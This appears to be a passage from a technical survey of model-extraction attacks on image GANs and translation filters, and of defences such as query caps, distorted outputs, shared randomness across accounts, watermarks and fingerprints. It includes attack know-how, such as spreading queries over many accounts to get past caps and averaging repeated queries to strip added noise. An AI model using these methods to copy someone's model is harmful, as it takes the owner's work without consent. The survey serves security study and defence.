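The fidelity distance of the anime copy was 19.67 on the large test set and 106.63 on the small one. FID computed from a small sample is too high, and *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) found that the excess is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of images. The excess at a given N differs between models. In one test, two GANs of the same design swapped ranks when N changed.

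*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proved that FID has no unbiased estimator (one whose average over many samples would equal the true value), so no formula can remove this error completely. A common partial remedy is to compute FID at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite one. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) tried this with samples of 150 medical images, and the extrapolation closed only 36% of the gap to the score from the full sample.

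Sampling error doesn't fully explain the score of 106.63. The copy and the target translated the same selfies, so a perfect copy would have produced the same 100 anime faces and scored zero. The distances to real anime faces also suggest a weakness in the copy. The target's distance was 13 points higher on the small test set than on the large one, while the copy's was 39 points higher. Sampling error alone should have raised the two distances by more similar amounts.

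The copy probably did worse on these selfies because they differed from the CelebA celebrity photographs it had trained on. The selfies came from the same collection as the target's training data. The large test set, LFW, consists of photographs of public figures, which are more like CelebA.

### Did a copy beat its target?

In super-resolution, each output has a right answer, the original large photograph. Szyller and colleagues used two measures of closeness, both higher for more similar images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares pixels:

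PSNR = 20 log₁₀(MAX / √MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. A root-mean-square error of 15 gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 24.6 decibels (dB). Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and patterns in small windows, and is 1 for identical images.

| Test set | Comparison | SSIM | PSNR |
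|---|---|---|---|
| DIV2K (the target's dataset) | Target to original | 0.74 | 24.67 |
| DIV2K | Copy to original | 0.80 | 23.24 |
| DIV2K | Copy to target | 0.75 | 24.74 |
| Outside benchmark | Target to original | 0.69 | 22.59 |
| Outside benchmark | Copy to original | 0.61 | 18.13 |
| Outside benchmark | Copy to target | 0.76 | 20.64 |

On DIV2K, the copy scored 0.06 higher than the target on SSIM but lower on PSNR. The SSIM lead is weak evidence that the copy was better, because the standard deviations over five runs were 0.05 for the target and 0.10 for the copy. On the outside benchmark, the copy scored lower on both measures, and its PSNR deficit of 4.46 dB corresponds to a mean squared error almost three times as large as the target's.

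### Asking people

FID doesn't measure whether people would notice the difference between a copy and its target, so Szyller and colleagues asked 125 people, recruited through social media and institutional channels, to rate translated images from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the result looked very much like a Monet painting of the scene, or an anime version of the person. For each style, participants rated ten images from the target and ten from the copy, in random order.

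The target anime filter had an average rating of 3.11 and its copy 3.08. The Monet target averaged 3.20 and its copy 2.91. In an ordinary significance test, the difference was significant for Monet (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸) but not for anime (p = 0.63).

With so many ratings, even a small difference can be statistically significant, while failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two models are equally good. Szyller and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the target is better by at least that much and one for whether the copy is. If the tests rule out both possibilities, the models count as equivalent. Szyller and colleagues set the limit at 0.3 on Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

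Both styles passed because the data ruled out differences larger than 0.11 rating points for anime and 0.38 for Monet, and the limit Szyller and colleagues calculated was about half a point. But the numbers they used as standard deviations in that calculation appear to be variances. The Monet values, 1.59 and 1.76, reproduce the reported p-value and the 0.38 only if they are variances. In that case the limit would be about 0.39 points, and Monet would pass very narrowly.

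The result also depends on the chosen limit, since the Monet copy would have failed under a stricter limit of 0.2. With only ten images per model, a few unusually good or bad ones could have shifted the averages.

The participants judged how well each filter worked, which is closer to accuracy than to fidelity. Nobody compared the copy's and the target's versions of the same selfie. Szyller and colleagues show examples where both models produced convincing anime faces but with different features, which wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to run a rival filter.

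Human judgments and FID also ranked the two copies differently. The difference in FID between copy and target, each measured against real examples, was smaller for Monet than for anime, but people noticed a difference only for Monet.

### How many queries the attack needed

Szyller and colleagues repeated the attacks with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the queries. The anime copy stopped improving at about half, or 80,000 queries, and the Monet copy at about three-quarters, or 10,000. The super-resolution copy was still improving with all 2,650. Quality dropped quickly with fewer queries. On the landscapes, the Monet copy's FID from real paintings was 71.42 with half the queries and 53.99 with all of them.

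An attacker can make each pair slightly more useful by altering it during training. Mirroring the images improved the FID of the smaller style attacks by about 5%. Cutting out random parts made the anime copy worse, perhaps because it removed context from the rest of the face. These changes don't require extra queries, so the owner can't detect them.

Szyller and colleagues estimated the cost of their attacks from OpenAI's price of $0.016 per generated 256-by-256-pixel image. At that price, the anime attack would cost about $1,250, the Monet attack $160 and the super-resolution attack $50. They regard these figures as upper bounds because OpenAI's model was much larger than the models they attacked.

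### When the attacker's images differ from the owner's

An attacker has to choose which images to send to the target. Zhao and colleagues distinguish attackers whose data resembles the target's training data from those whose data comes from another domain. Even within one domain, the match is rarely exact. Mi and colleagues used pictures from a public collection of animal photographs to copy a GAN that turns horses into zebras. The target was trained mainly on images of horses in the wild, but the collection also included paintings and sculptures of horses. The target failed to turn some of these into zebras, and the failures became training examples for the copy.

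This mismatch is called domain shift. Previous attacks on classifiers tried to reduce it by choosing better queries. Labels help with that choice because a change of label shows that an input has crossed a boundary. It isn't clear which translated images are most informative about a translation GAN, so Mi and colleagues changed how the copy learns from the queries instead of changing the queries.

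They treat the failed zebras as noise, which makes sense for an attacker who wants a working filter. For an attacker who wants fidelity, a failed zebra is a correct example of what the target does with a sculpture. Mi and colleagues measured success at both goals on the target's own test images, where such failures should be rarer. Their results therefore don't show whether the copy reproduces the target's behaviour on unusual horses.

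### Matching the fine detail

The first change is a penalty on differences in fine detail, which GANs tend to get wrong more often than broad shapes and colours. The penalty uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a smaller, blurred version and several layers of detail. In its simplest form, the transform replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference.

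Suppose the target draws zebra stripes as pixels of 0, 200, 0 and 200, and the copy draws four grey pixels of 100. The averages are 100 for both, so the blurred versions are identical. But the half-differences are 100 for the target and 0 for the copy, so the missing stripes show up in the detail layers.

Write H(·) for the detail layers, which cover horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences. With T(x) the target's translation of x and C(x) the copy's, the penalty and the total loss are

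L_w = E‖H(C(x)) − H(T(x))‖₁

L = L_o + αL_w

L_o is the usual loss for the copy's design. Mi and colleagues raised α gradually to 0.15 for style transfer and 0.25 for super-resolution, so that the penalty wouldn't disrupt the rest of training. They argue that the penalty also makes the copy simpler and less likely to fit noise. This claim is less obvious, because the penalty pushes the copy to match all of the target's fine detail, including any flaws.

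### Looking for a flat minimum

The second change, sharpness-aware minimization, affects how training adjusts the weights w to lower the loss L(w). Some low points of the loss lie in narrow valleys, where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. Others lie in wide valleys, which this method favors. Domain shift moves the valleys slightly, because the loss on the attacker's horse images differs from the loss on the owner's. This move should raise the loss less for a copy in a wide valley.

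The method defines sharpness as the largest increase in the loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Training then minimizes the sharpness plus the loss. The two L(w) terms cancel, which leaves the worst loss nearby. For example, w² and 100w² both have a minimum of zero at w = 0. With ρ = 0.05, the value Mi and colleagues used for style transfer, the worst loss nearby is 0.0025 for w² and 0.25 for 100w². The first minimum therefore scores better under this method, while both score the same under ordinary training.

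Finding the exact worst point is too slow, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Take a trial step of length ρ in that direction: ε = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + ε.
4. Go back to w and update the weights with the second gradient.

This needs two gradient calculations per step instead of one. Mi and colleagues apply it to every generator and discriminator in the copy. They found no earlier report of training GANs this way.

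### What the two changes achieved

Mi and colleagues compared their attack with that of Szyller and colleagues on horses and on photographs turned into Van Gogh paintings:

| Task | Attack | Queries | Copy to real examples (FID) | Copy to target (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to zebra | Szyller | 2,623 | 115.09 | 75.65 |
| Horse to zebra | Szyller | 5,372 | 86.88 | 59.96 |
| Horse to zebra | Mi | 2,623 | 82.63 | 57.87 |
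| Photograph to Van Gogh | Szyller | 2,000 | 112.31 | 59.83 |
| Photograph to Van Gogh | Szyller | 4,000 | 120.55 | 64.27 |
| Photograph to Van Gogh | Mi | 2,000 | 110.00 | 59.09 |

For zebras, the new attack did slightly better than the old one with half as many queries, but it still fell short of the target, which had an FID of 63.08 from real zebras. With 2,623 queries, adding the wavelet penalty alone lowered the copy's FID from 115.09 to 100.69, and adding sharpness-aware training alone lowered it to 104.04.

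The results are much less convincing for Van Gogh paintings than for zebras. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) avoids FID's bias in small samples. On zebras, KID (multiplied by 100) fell from 5.59 to 2.55, a drop far larger than the reported standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.24. On Van Gogh paintings, it fell only from 3.01 to 2.66, with standard deviations of about 0.4. Doubling the queries in the older attack also made the Van Gogh copy worse. Mi and colleagues attribute the limited value of extra queries to domain shift, but a difference between training runs could also explain it.

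The super-resolution test used frames from anime films, and the target was a published model trained on photographs. The new attack brought the copy's output about 2 dB closer to the target's, reducing the mean squared error by more than a third. The copy also improved on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, where lower is better. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the paper gives the new copy's difference from the target as 0.141 in one place and 0.077 in another.

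### Commercial services and their prices

Mi and colleagues also tried both attacks on three filters that companies sell. Two were cartoon effects for faces from Imglarger, and the third was a cartoon effect for landscapes from Baidu AI Cloud. They used 2,000 images for each. The new attack got closer to the service every time:

| Filter | Szyller (FID) | Mi (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, flat cartoon | 63.20 | 59.61 |
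| Faces, 3D cartoon | 60.89 | 51.67 |
| Landscapes, cartoon | 68.55 | 64.65 |

Mi and colleagues conclude that the services are "extremely vulnerable", but the numbers alone don't establish this. They come from only 200 faces and 150 landscapes, so sampling error could account for much of each score. The paper also doesn't report how far an unrelated cartoon filter's images would be from the same service's, which would help readers judge whether an FID of 52 is close. Only the 3D cartoon effect improved by clearly more than the standard deviation of the KID scores. However, the sample images do look similar to the services' own results.

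The companies charge much more for translating an image than for classifying one. Mi and colleagues list these prices per image:

| Company | Image translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu AI Cloud | $0.0064 to $0.0614 | $0.00029 to $0.00041 |
| VanceAI | $0.035 | not listed |
| Imglarger | $0.09 | not listed |
| Amazon | not listed | $0.0008 to $0.001 |
| Google Cloud | not listed | $0.001 to $0.0015 |

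At the translation prices, 2,000 queries would cost about $13 to $180. The 80,000 queries in Szyller and colleagues' anime attack would cost about $500 to $7,200, so saving queries matters more here than in attacks on classifiers. Hu and Pang's 50,000 queries would cost $320 to $4,500 at these prices, instead of the $73.50 they estimated. Even then, the queries would probably cost much less than a company spends to collect data and develop a model.

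### Copying from a single image

Attackers can copy some image-translation models with far fewer queries. *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example* (Spingarn and Michaeli, 2024; earlier titled *Stealing Image-to-Image Translation Models With a Single Query*) showed that one input and its output can be enough. The attacker may not even need to send a query, because companies and researchers often publish an example input and output from their model.

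The method is simple. The attacker trains a network to turn the one input into the one output by minimizing the squared difference between pixels:

min ‖T(x) − C(x)‖²

There is no discriminator. Training took between 4 and 23 minutes on one graphics processor in the experiments whose times they report.

One image is enough because it contains many small examples. In many models that sharpen or clean up images, each output pixel depends mostly on a small patch of the input around it, called the receptive field. If the model also treats every part of the image in the same way, each patch and its output pixel form a separate training example. Spingarn and Michaeli found that several noise-removal models had effective receptive fields of at most about 50 by 50 pixels. A 512 by 512 pixel image contains more than 200,000 overlapping patches of that size, though neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

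In the simplest case, the model is a single linear filter. A filter that computes each output pixel from a 3-by-3 patch has nine unknown weights. Each output pixel gives one linear equation, so nine output pixels are generally enough to solve for all the weights. Tramèr and colleagues used the same reasoning to recover a logistic regression from a few queries. Spingarn and Michaeli cite a theorem that training almost surely finds the exact filter if the image has at least as many pixels as the receptive field.

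They tested the explanation on networks with random weights, using one image of 320 by 320 pixels. The copies got worse as the target's receptive field grew from 7 by 7 to 61 by 61 pixels. Adding parameters without enlarging the receptive field made much less difference. Larger example images gave better copies, as the explanation predicts.

A single photograph would not be enough to train the original model, because a real high-resolution photograph contains detail that no model can predict from the low-resolution version. The target's output contains no such unpredictable detail, since the target computes all of it from the input. Spingarn and Michaeli compare this to fitting a cubic polynomial, which four exact points determine completely but measurements with random errors never determine exactly.

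### Where a single image falls short

Spingarn and Michaeli counted a copy as successful if its PSNR against the target was above 34.15 dB, which means a typical error below 5 on the scale from 0 to 255. These are some of their results with one example of 512 by 512 pixels:

| Target | Task | Trained as a GAN? | Same damage in every image (dB) | Damage varies (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | Super-resolution | No | 48.47 | 41.05 |
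| SRGAN | Super-resolution | Yes | 38.10 | 33.95 |
| SCUNet | Noise removal | No | 38.51 | 35.14 |
| SCUNet-G | Noise removal | Yes | 36.98 | 32.17 |

Copies did worse when the damage to the images varied, because one example shows how the target handles only one kind of blur or noise. With real photographs of many kinds, a single small example produced a very poor copy. A copy of SRGAN reached 22.38 dB from one example of 128 by 128 pixels, 32.54 dB from twenty and 38.54 dB from nearly the whole dataset.

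GANs were also harder to copy than other models. SCUNet-G has the same design as SCUNet and differs mainly in its training, which included a discriminator and a measure of visual similarity. In a separate test, Spingarn and Michaeli trained an ordinary version and a GAN version of a network that predicts one microscope stain from another. The copy of the GAN version reached 28.56 dB, compared with 34.56 dB for the copy of the ordinary version. They suggest that GANs respond more strongly to small changes in the input. A function that changes abruptly takes more examples to learn than a smooth one.

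Even so, the copy of the GAN version did the task almost as well as its target. Compared with real stained images, the copy's outputs scored 23.86 dB and the target's scored 25.13 dB.

Spingarn and Michaeli also copied commercial and published models for medical images, including two from the company Visiopharm that find cell nuclei and tumours. All the copies scored above 31 dB, a level that Spingarn and Michaeli describe as barely distinguishable from the target. However, 31 dB is below the threshold they used for the other models. When they had only one example image, they trained on one half and tested on the other, which is an easier test than using an image from a new patient or microscope.

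The experiments didn't include GANs that turn photos into Monet paintings, faces into anime or horses into zebras. These are probably harder to copy from one image. A model has to recognize a horse to place the stripes, and a small patch of brown may not show whether it belongs to a horse or a fence. An anime filter may also need the whole face to place the eyes. For such models, one picture could provide only one training example instead of thousands.

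### Copying styles from newer commercial models

Developers who train open models on commercial images also collect pairs of photographs and their stylized versions. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes how the builders of AnyEdit, a dataset for training image editors, ran photographs through the commercial filter service Prisma. *RAPID* (2026) notes that attackers who copy a text-to-image service often start from an open diffusion model.

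*OmniConsistency* (Song, Liu and Shou, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to redraw photographs in 22 styles, including anime, watercolour and pixel art. It then trained small add-ons for Flux, an open diffusion model, on the pairs of original and redrawn images. One set of add-ons learned the styles, and another learned to keep the people and layout of the original photograph. The paper reports that the result performs comparably to GPT-4o. Training used only 80 to 150 pairs per style, 2,600 in total, while Szyller and colleagues used 14,034 for Monet alone. Flux could already draw in many styles, so it had much less to learn than a network starting from random weights.

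Song and colleagues also dealt with failed translations more directly. People checked more than 5,000 pairs and removed those where GPT-4o had changed someone's age, skin tone or pose, or distorted details. Mi and colleagues could have discarded the failed zebras in the same way, since 2,623 images are few enough to check by hand. Discarding failures makes the copy more useful but less faithful.

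The developers of EasyControl, another set of add-ons for diffusion models, used even fewer pairs for a task similar to Szyller's anime filter. According to *Implementation of EasyControl*, they used 100 photographs of Asian faces and GPT-4o's versions of them to train an add-on that redraws portraits in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. They show eight sets of sample images but no measurements. They describe the add-on as intended for Asian portraits, so it may work less well on other faces.

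## Changing what the interface returns, as a defence

An owner who sells or publishes images can't hide them from attackers, but can control how many each customer gets and how closely they follow the target's ordinary output. Hu and Pang see little an owner can do against fidelity extraction except limit queries, because an attacker can always train a model on whatever the interface returns. They say the owner can counter accuracy extraction by returning a distorted sample of what the target can make, which should leave the copy farther from the training data.

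### Limiting queries

A cap on queries has to be low to make a copy worse, because copies of the face generator improved little beyond 50,000 images. A cap of 10,000 would have reduced the quality of the weaker SNGAN copy, but it would also turn away honest customers who need many images.

An attacker can also open several accounts. Fifty accounts with 1,000 images each would supply the 50,000 images needed for the basic attack. Under the Google pricing that Hu and Pang used, the first thousand requests each month are free, so these images would cost nothing. Some attacks need far fewer images. The two-stage attack starts from about a hundred, and Spingarn and Michaeli copied several sharpening and noise-removal models from a single example.

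### Why a distorted sample should help

A copy learns the distribution of the images the attacker receives, distorted or not. Suppose the returned images have an FID of 25 from the training data, and the copy gets within an FID of 1 of the returned images. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so the copy's accuracy distance is between (5 − 1)² = 16 and (5 + 1)² = 36. More queries can't bring it below 16 unless the copy happens to miss the returned images by an FID of more than 1, in the direction of the real data.

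Honest customers receive the same images, however, so the owner needs a distortion that misleads a network in training but doesn't bother people. Such a distortion would usually increase the fidelity distance too, since images that differ more from the training data also tend to differ more from the target's ordinary output.

Hu and Pang tested six distortions on their PGGAN face generator. Two change the latent codes before the generator uses them, and four alter the finished images.

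### Moving the latent codes

In linear interpolation, the owner picks two of the codes that users have sent and gives the generator nine points on the line between them. The owner repeats this until there are as many images as users asked for. Hu and Pang say this should work because the nine images resemble one another and because the new codes don't follow the distribution that the target was trained on.

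The mismatch looks large in theory. Each of the 512 numbers in a random code has a variance of 1, so the code's length is about √512, or 22.6. Averaging two codes halves the variance, so their midpoint has a length of about √256, or 16. The lengths of random codes typically vary by only about 0.7, so a code this short would almost never have appeared in the generator's training.

Yet the short codes probably did little harm here, since Hu and Pang had queried PGGAN with even shorter codes without making the copies worse. If PGGAN rescales its codes, their length doesn't matter, and the direction of the midpoint of two random codes is as random as that of either code.

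The remaining factor is the similarity between images. If the nine points are evenly spaced, neighbouring codes are 8 to 11 degrees apart, while two random codes are about 90 degrees apart. A batch of 50,000 images would come from only about 11,000 random codes, so it would contain less variety than its size suggests. An attacker can make up for this by collecting more images, since 90,000 would draw on about 20,000 codes.

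Semantic interpolation changes the mix of faces itself. The owner chooses 12 attributes: male, young, smiling, mouth slightly open, lipstick, eyeglasses, hat, moustache, bald, receding hairline, black hair and wavy hair. For each attribute, the owner does the following:

1. Train a network to score how strongly a face shows the attribute.
2. Score images made from random codes, and keep the codes with the highest and lowest scores.
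3. Fit a flat boundary between these two groups of codes, using a linear support vector machine.
4. Move a user's code at right angles to the boundary, by a distance of 3 in these experiments, and generate the image.

One code produces 12 images, each with a different attribute changed. A move of 3 is large, because random codes have a standard deviation of 1 in any direction. Only about one random code in 740 lies more than 3 units towards baldness. Under this defence, one image in 12 is moved 3 units that way, and about half of those would end up beyond 3, or one image in 24 overall. A copy trained on these images would produce far too many extreme faces, and collecting more images wouldn't correct the proportions.

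### Altering the finished images

The other four defences alter the image itself. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel. Its variance is 0.001, which implies a typical change of about 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale if the variance is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial noise is a small change calculated to make ResNet-50, an image classifier, label every face as a goldfish. The Gaussian filter blurs the image slightly, so that each pixel keeps about 84% of its own value and takes the rest from its neighbours. JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 85, discards some fine detail.

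Hu and Pang ran the basic attack against each defence with 10,000 to 90,000 queries. All six defences increased the accuracy distance of the PGGAN copies, and the results for SNGAN copies were similar. The results were published as line charts without exact values, so the size of each effect is hard to judge. The table gives the trend and PIQE, one of their two image-quality scores, where lower is supposed to be better.

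| Defence | Effect as queries increased | PIQE |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.66 |
| Semantic interpolation | Held up | 40.04 |
| Gaussian noise | Held up | 23.64 |
| Linear interpolation | Weakened | 42.62 |
| Adversarial noise | Weakened | 37.91 |
| Gaussian filter | Weakened | 47.80 |
| JPEG compression | Weakened | 35.99 |

The size of the lasting distortion may explain this pattern. Semantic interpolation and Gaussian noise keep the returned images far from the training data, no matter how many the attacker collects. Slight blur, light compression and minimal adversarial noise barely change the images, so a copy trained on enough of them can still come close to the training data.

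### Removing the noise

Gaussian noise was the most effective defence in these tests. Hu and Pang acknowledge that attackers might remove it, but they did not test this. FID rises when images become grainy, so a copy that had learned to draw good faces with grain on top would have a poor accuracy distance. An attacker could clean up the copy's images with an ordinary noise-removal network and might recover much of the lost accuracy.

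The attacker could also reduce the noise in the images before training. If the interface adds fresh noise each time, sending the same code 16 times and averaging the results would cut the typical error from 8 to 2. Doing this for 50,000 images would take 800,000 queries and cost about $1,200 at the Google price. A cheaper option is to add similar noise to the copy's images before passing them to its discriminator. Both sets of images would then be equally noisy, so the copy would only have to match the underlying faces.

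### Does image quality suffer?

Hu and Pang conclude that their defences don't affect image quality. Their sample pictures do look good, but the scores are poor evidence. NIQE, the other measure they used, was 18.87 for the undefended images and for all six defences, whereas a useful measure of quality should change at least a little with noise, blur and compression. The images may have been too small, since NIQE normally analyses blocks of 96 by 96 pixels and these images were 64 by 64.

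The PIQE score did change, but it was much better for the noisy images than for the clean ones (23.64 versus 42.66). Adding noise is unlikely to have improved the service. A survey like the one Szyller and colleagues ran for style filters, with people rating defended and undefended images, would be more convincing.

Neither score measures whether users get the image they asked for. Both kinds of interpolation replace the user's code, so they could drive away customers who chose a GAN to control details through the code. Noise, blur and compression don't have this problem, but they would bother customers who need clean images for print or training another model.

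Hu later concluded in his dissertation that GAN extraction is difficult to prevent, and that checking who owns a suspect model could deter thieves instead.

### Defences for image-translation GANs

The interpolation defences are unsuitable for a filter that turns selfies into anime characters, because the user wants to see their own face. Szyller and colleagues instead tried to adapt several defences designed for other models.

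Szyller and colleagues began with DAWN, a watermarking method for classifiers. DAWN gives wrong labels for a small share of queries and records them. A copy trained on the answers learns these mistakes, and the owner can later check whether a suspect model makes them too. Image-translation GANs have no labels to change, so they altered 0.5% of the returned images by blurring them, removing their colour or adding text. That would be about 70 of the 14,034 images in the Monet attack. Traces of the watermark appeared in the copies early in training and then disappeared, probably because too few images were altered for learning them to improve the copy much.

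They also tried to hide a string of bits, or fingerprint, in every returned image, using a method that had worked for other GANs. In their tests, either the network that hides the bits produced random pixels, or the detector did no better than guessing. Because the fingerprint never worked properly, the experiment doesn't show whether a copy of the GAN would inherit a working one.

Szyller and colleagues tried to disrupt the copy's training by adding adversarial noise to the images the target returned. They calculated the noise with the target's discriminator, and it could change each pixel by up to 0.25, a quarter of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The copy still trained normally, because noise that fooled the target's discriminator didn't fool the copy's. Similarly, altered inputs that disrupted a CycleGAN did not disrupt a Pix2Pix model.

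An owner could calculate the noise to suit the copy's design, but would have to know that design, and the attacker could change it. Training several target models of different designs might produce noise that works against more designs, but Szyller and colleagues consider this too expensive. They also cite research suggesting that such noise gives only temporary protection, since it is unlikely to work on newer designs. The owner can't alter images an attacker has already saved, so the attacker can wait for a better network.

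### Detecting an attack from its queries

Another approach is to leave the images alone and look for suspicious customers. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a batch of recent queries with earlier queries from honest users. They turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the statistic behind the Kernel Inception Distance:

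MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are recent queries, y and y′ are earlier ones, and k measures how similar two queries are. If recent queries resemble one another more than they resemble earlier ones, the MMD is high. The detector raises an alarm when the MMD exceeds a threshold set using only honest traffic.

The researchers tested this detector only on text queries to language models, with 14 pairings of attack and honest traffic. In batches of 1,500 queries, it raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest batches and caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of batches when 10% of the queries were the attacker's, but only 59.0% when 5% were. An alarm on a mixed batch doesn't show which customer is responsible.

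The method depends on clean records of honest traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of those records, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest batches. Attackers can also choose less conspicuous queries. In one test where attack queries made up a twentieth of the traffic, this reduced detection from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

These results may not carry over to image generators. Liu and colleagues found that PRADA, which was developed to detect attacks on image classifiers, flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers when they applied it to text. A detector developed for text could do equally badly on images.

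For a GAN that takes latent codes, the number of queries may be the only sign of an attack. Honest users and attackers can both send random codes from the same normal distribution, so comparing the distributions of their queries would show no difference. With image-translation filters, the queries may be easier to tell apart, because an attacker might send celebrity portraits while customers send casual selfies. Szyller and colleagues argue that detectors of this kind don't apply to their attack, since the attacker sends natural images from the same domain as the owner's, but they did not test any detectors on their queries.

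### Giving every account the same random choices

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts. The method gives different accounts similar images without reducing the quality or variety of the images each customer receives.

In the simplest version, the owner uses a secret list of random codes. Every account gets the image from the first code on its first request, the image from the second code on its second request, and so on. A customer with one account sees an ordinary random sample. An attacker who requests 1,000 images from each of 50 accounts gets the same 1,000 images 50 times, so a limit on each account also limits how many different images the attacker can collect in total.

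The paper also bounds the gap between a copy's performance on its training images and its performance on new ones. With K accounts making T requests each, this bound normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). Under the defence, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so with 50 accounts it is about seven times as large.

When users send written requests or choose a category, the owner sorts similar requests into groups and keeps a separate list of random codes for each group. The owner can also mix shared and fresh randomness:

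z = √α · z_shared + √(1 − α) · z_fresh

The result still follows the usual normal distribution for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 there is no defence, and with α = 1 the accounts share all their randomness.

Diao and colleagues tested the method on EDM2, a family of diffusion models trained on ImageNet. A small model learned from a million images by a larger one, collected through 50 simulated accounts. To imitate mistakes in sorting, they put each request in the right group only with probability β, which they set equal to α. The results were:

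| α and β | Large target: accuracy distance | Large target: fidelity distance | Small target: accuracy distance | Small target: fidelity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.50 | 4.53 | 9.39 | 2.80 |
| 0.7 | 9.20 | 5.20 | 9.75 | 3.13 |
| 0.9 | 21.09 | 16.32 | 22.67 | 13.61 |
| 1 | 29.8 | 26.95 | 25.94 | 29.76 |

At full strength, the defence made the copies much worse on both measures. The copy of the large target had a lower loss on its training images than without the defence (0.130 versus 0.301) but a much higher loss on new images (0.848 versus 0.340), which suggests that it had memorized the few distinct images it was trained on. At 0.7, the defence had little effect. Because α and β changed together, the experiment doesn't show whether more sharing or better sorting made the copies worse.

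The paper also reports tests on language models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 43.59% on a set of school mathematics problems. Training it on a larger model's answers raised its score to 73.39% without the defence, but only to 62.72% with it. In that test, similar requests shared their randomness 70% of the time.

The researchers did not test GANs, and the method would suit only some of them. It would best suit a service that returns a new random face on request. The owner has to choose the randomness, so an attacker who can send latent codes could defeat the method by sending different ones from each account. An image-translation GAN that always gives the same output for the same photograph has no randomness to share.

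Even there, "lossless" applies to each account separately. With α = 1, every new customer of a face generator would receive the same first face, a problem for anyone who wants a unique profile picture. Lowering α would make the faces differ more but weaken the defence. Diao and colleagues recognize a related problem for researchers who deliberately use many accounts, and suggest giving them separate access without the shared randomness.

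## Showing that a suspect generator is a copy

An owner who can't prevent copying may still be able to show that it happened. Usually the owner sees only the images that a suspect service returns. The service could be running the target's own weights, leaked by an employee or taken by a hacker, or a copy trained on images the target generated. It could also be running a model that its developer trained independently on similar photographs. A good test detects both kinds of theft without flagging the independently trained model.

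### A logo that appears only on a secret input

Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, trained generators to add a logo to the image whenever the latent code contains a secret pattern. To make such a trigger code, the owner takes an ordinary code z and replaces five of its numbers with −10:

x_w = b ⊙ z + c(1 − b)

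Here b is a list of ones and zeros that marks which numbers to keep, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and c is −10. A number drawn from a bell curve falls that far from zero less than once in 10²² draws, so ordinary users never see the logo. The generator learns the response through an extra term in its loss:

L = L_G + λ(1 − SSIM(G(x_w), y_w))

SSIM is the structural similarity score, and y_w is the normal image for z with the logo pasted on. The owner tests a suspect generator by sending it trigger codes and looking for the logo in its output.

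The test works only if the suspect service uses the codes it receives. *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks against Model Stealing* (Hu and Pang, 2025) replaced every incoming code with a random one, and the test failed even on stolen weights.

An extracted copy doesn't have the trigger because the attacker trains it on ordinary images, none of which shows the logo. The target's response to a trigger code is part of the function G, but it has practically no weight in the distribution p_g, which the copy learns.

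Ong and colleagues also write a signature into the weights. Some layers multiply their signals by scaling factors, and an extra loss makes each factor positive or negative to match a secret string of bits. Their version of DCGAN can hold 448 bits. The owner needs the suspect's weights to read the signature. An extracted copy has new weights without the signature, so this method helps only when the thief stole the original weights.

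### A fingerprint hidden in the training images

In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) aim to trace deepfakes to the model that made them. They train two networks together: an encoder that hides a 100-bit string in an image and a decoder that reads it back. The encoder then hides the same string in every training image, and the developer trains the GAN as usual. The discriminator detects the faint pattern in every real image, so the generator has to reproduce it.

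The decoder read at least 98% of the bits correctly from generated images in nearly every test. The lowest figure was 93%, for a PGGAN trained on images of bedrooms. Two older hiding methods, which alter the way JPEG files store an image, didn't carry over to the generator, and the decoded bits were no more accurate than guesses.

Yu and colleagues count an image as a match if at least 75 of the 100 bits agree. If an unmarked image gives random bits, the chance of a false match is

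P = Σ C(100, i) / 2¹⁰⁰, summed over i from 75 to 100, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷

Unlike the trigger, the fingerprint is in the images that an attacker collects, so a copy could learn it too.

### Training a classifier to recognize copies

Hu and Pang propose a test that adds no mark to the target. Their method, GAN-Guards, assumes that copies share characteristics with the target that independent models lack, and trains a classifier to find them. The owner does the following:

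1. Train the target on one part of a dataset, or use a target that is already finished.
2. Make a copy of it by the basic extraction attack, using 50,000 of its images.
3. Train an independent model of the same design on a separate part of the dataset.
4. Generate 100,000 images from the target and 100,000 from the copy, and label them "stolen". Generate 200,000 from the independent model and label them "honest".
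5. Train the image classifier ResNet-50 to tell the two groups apart.
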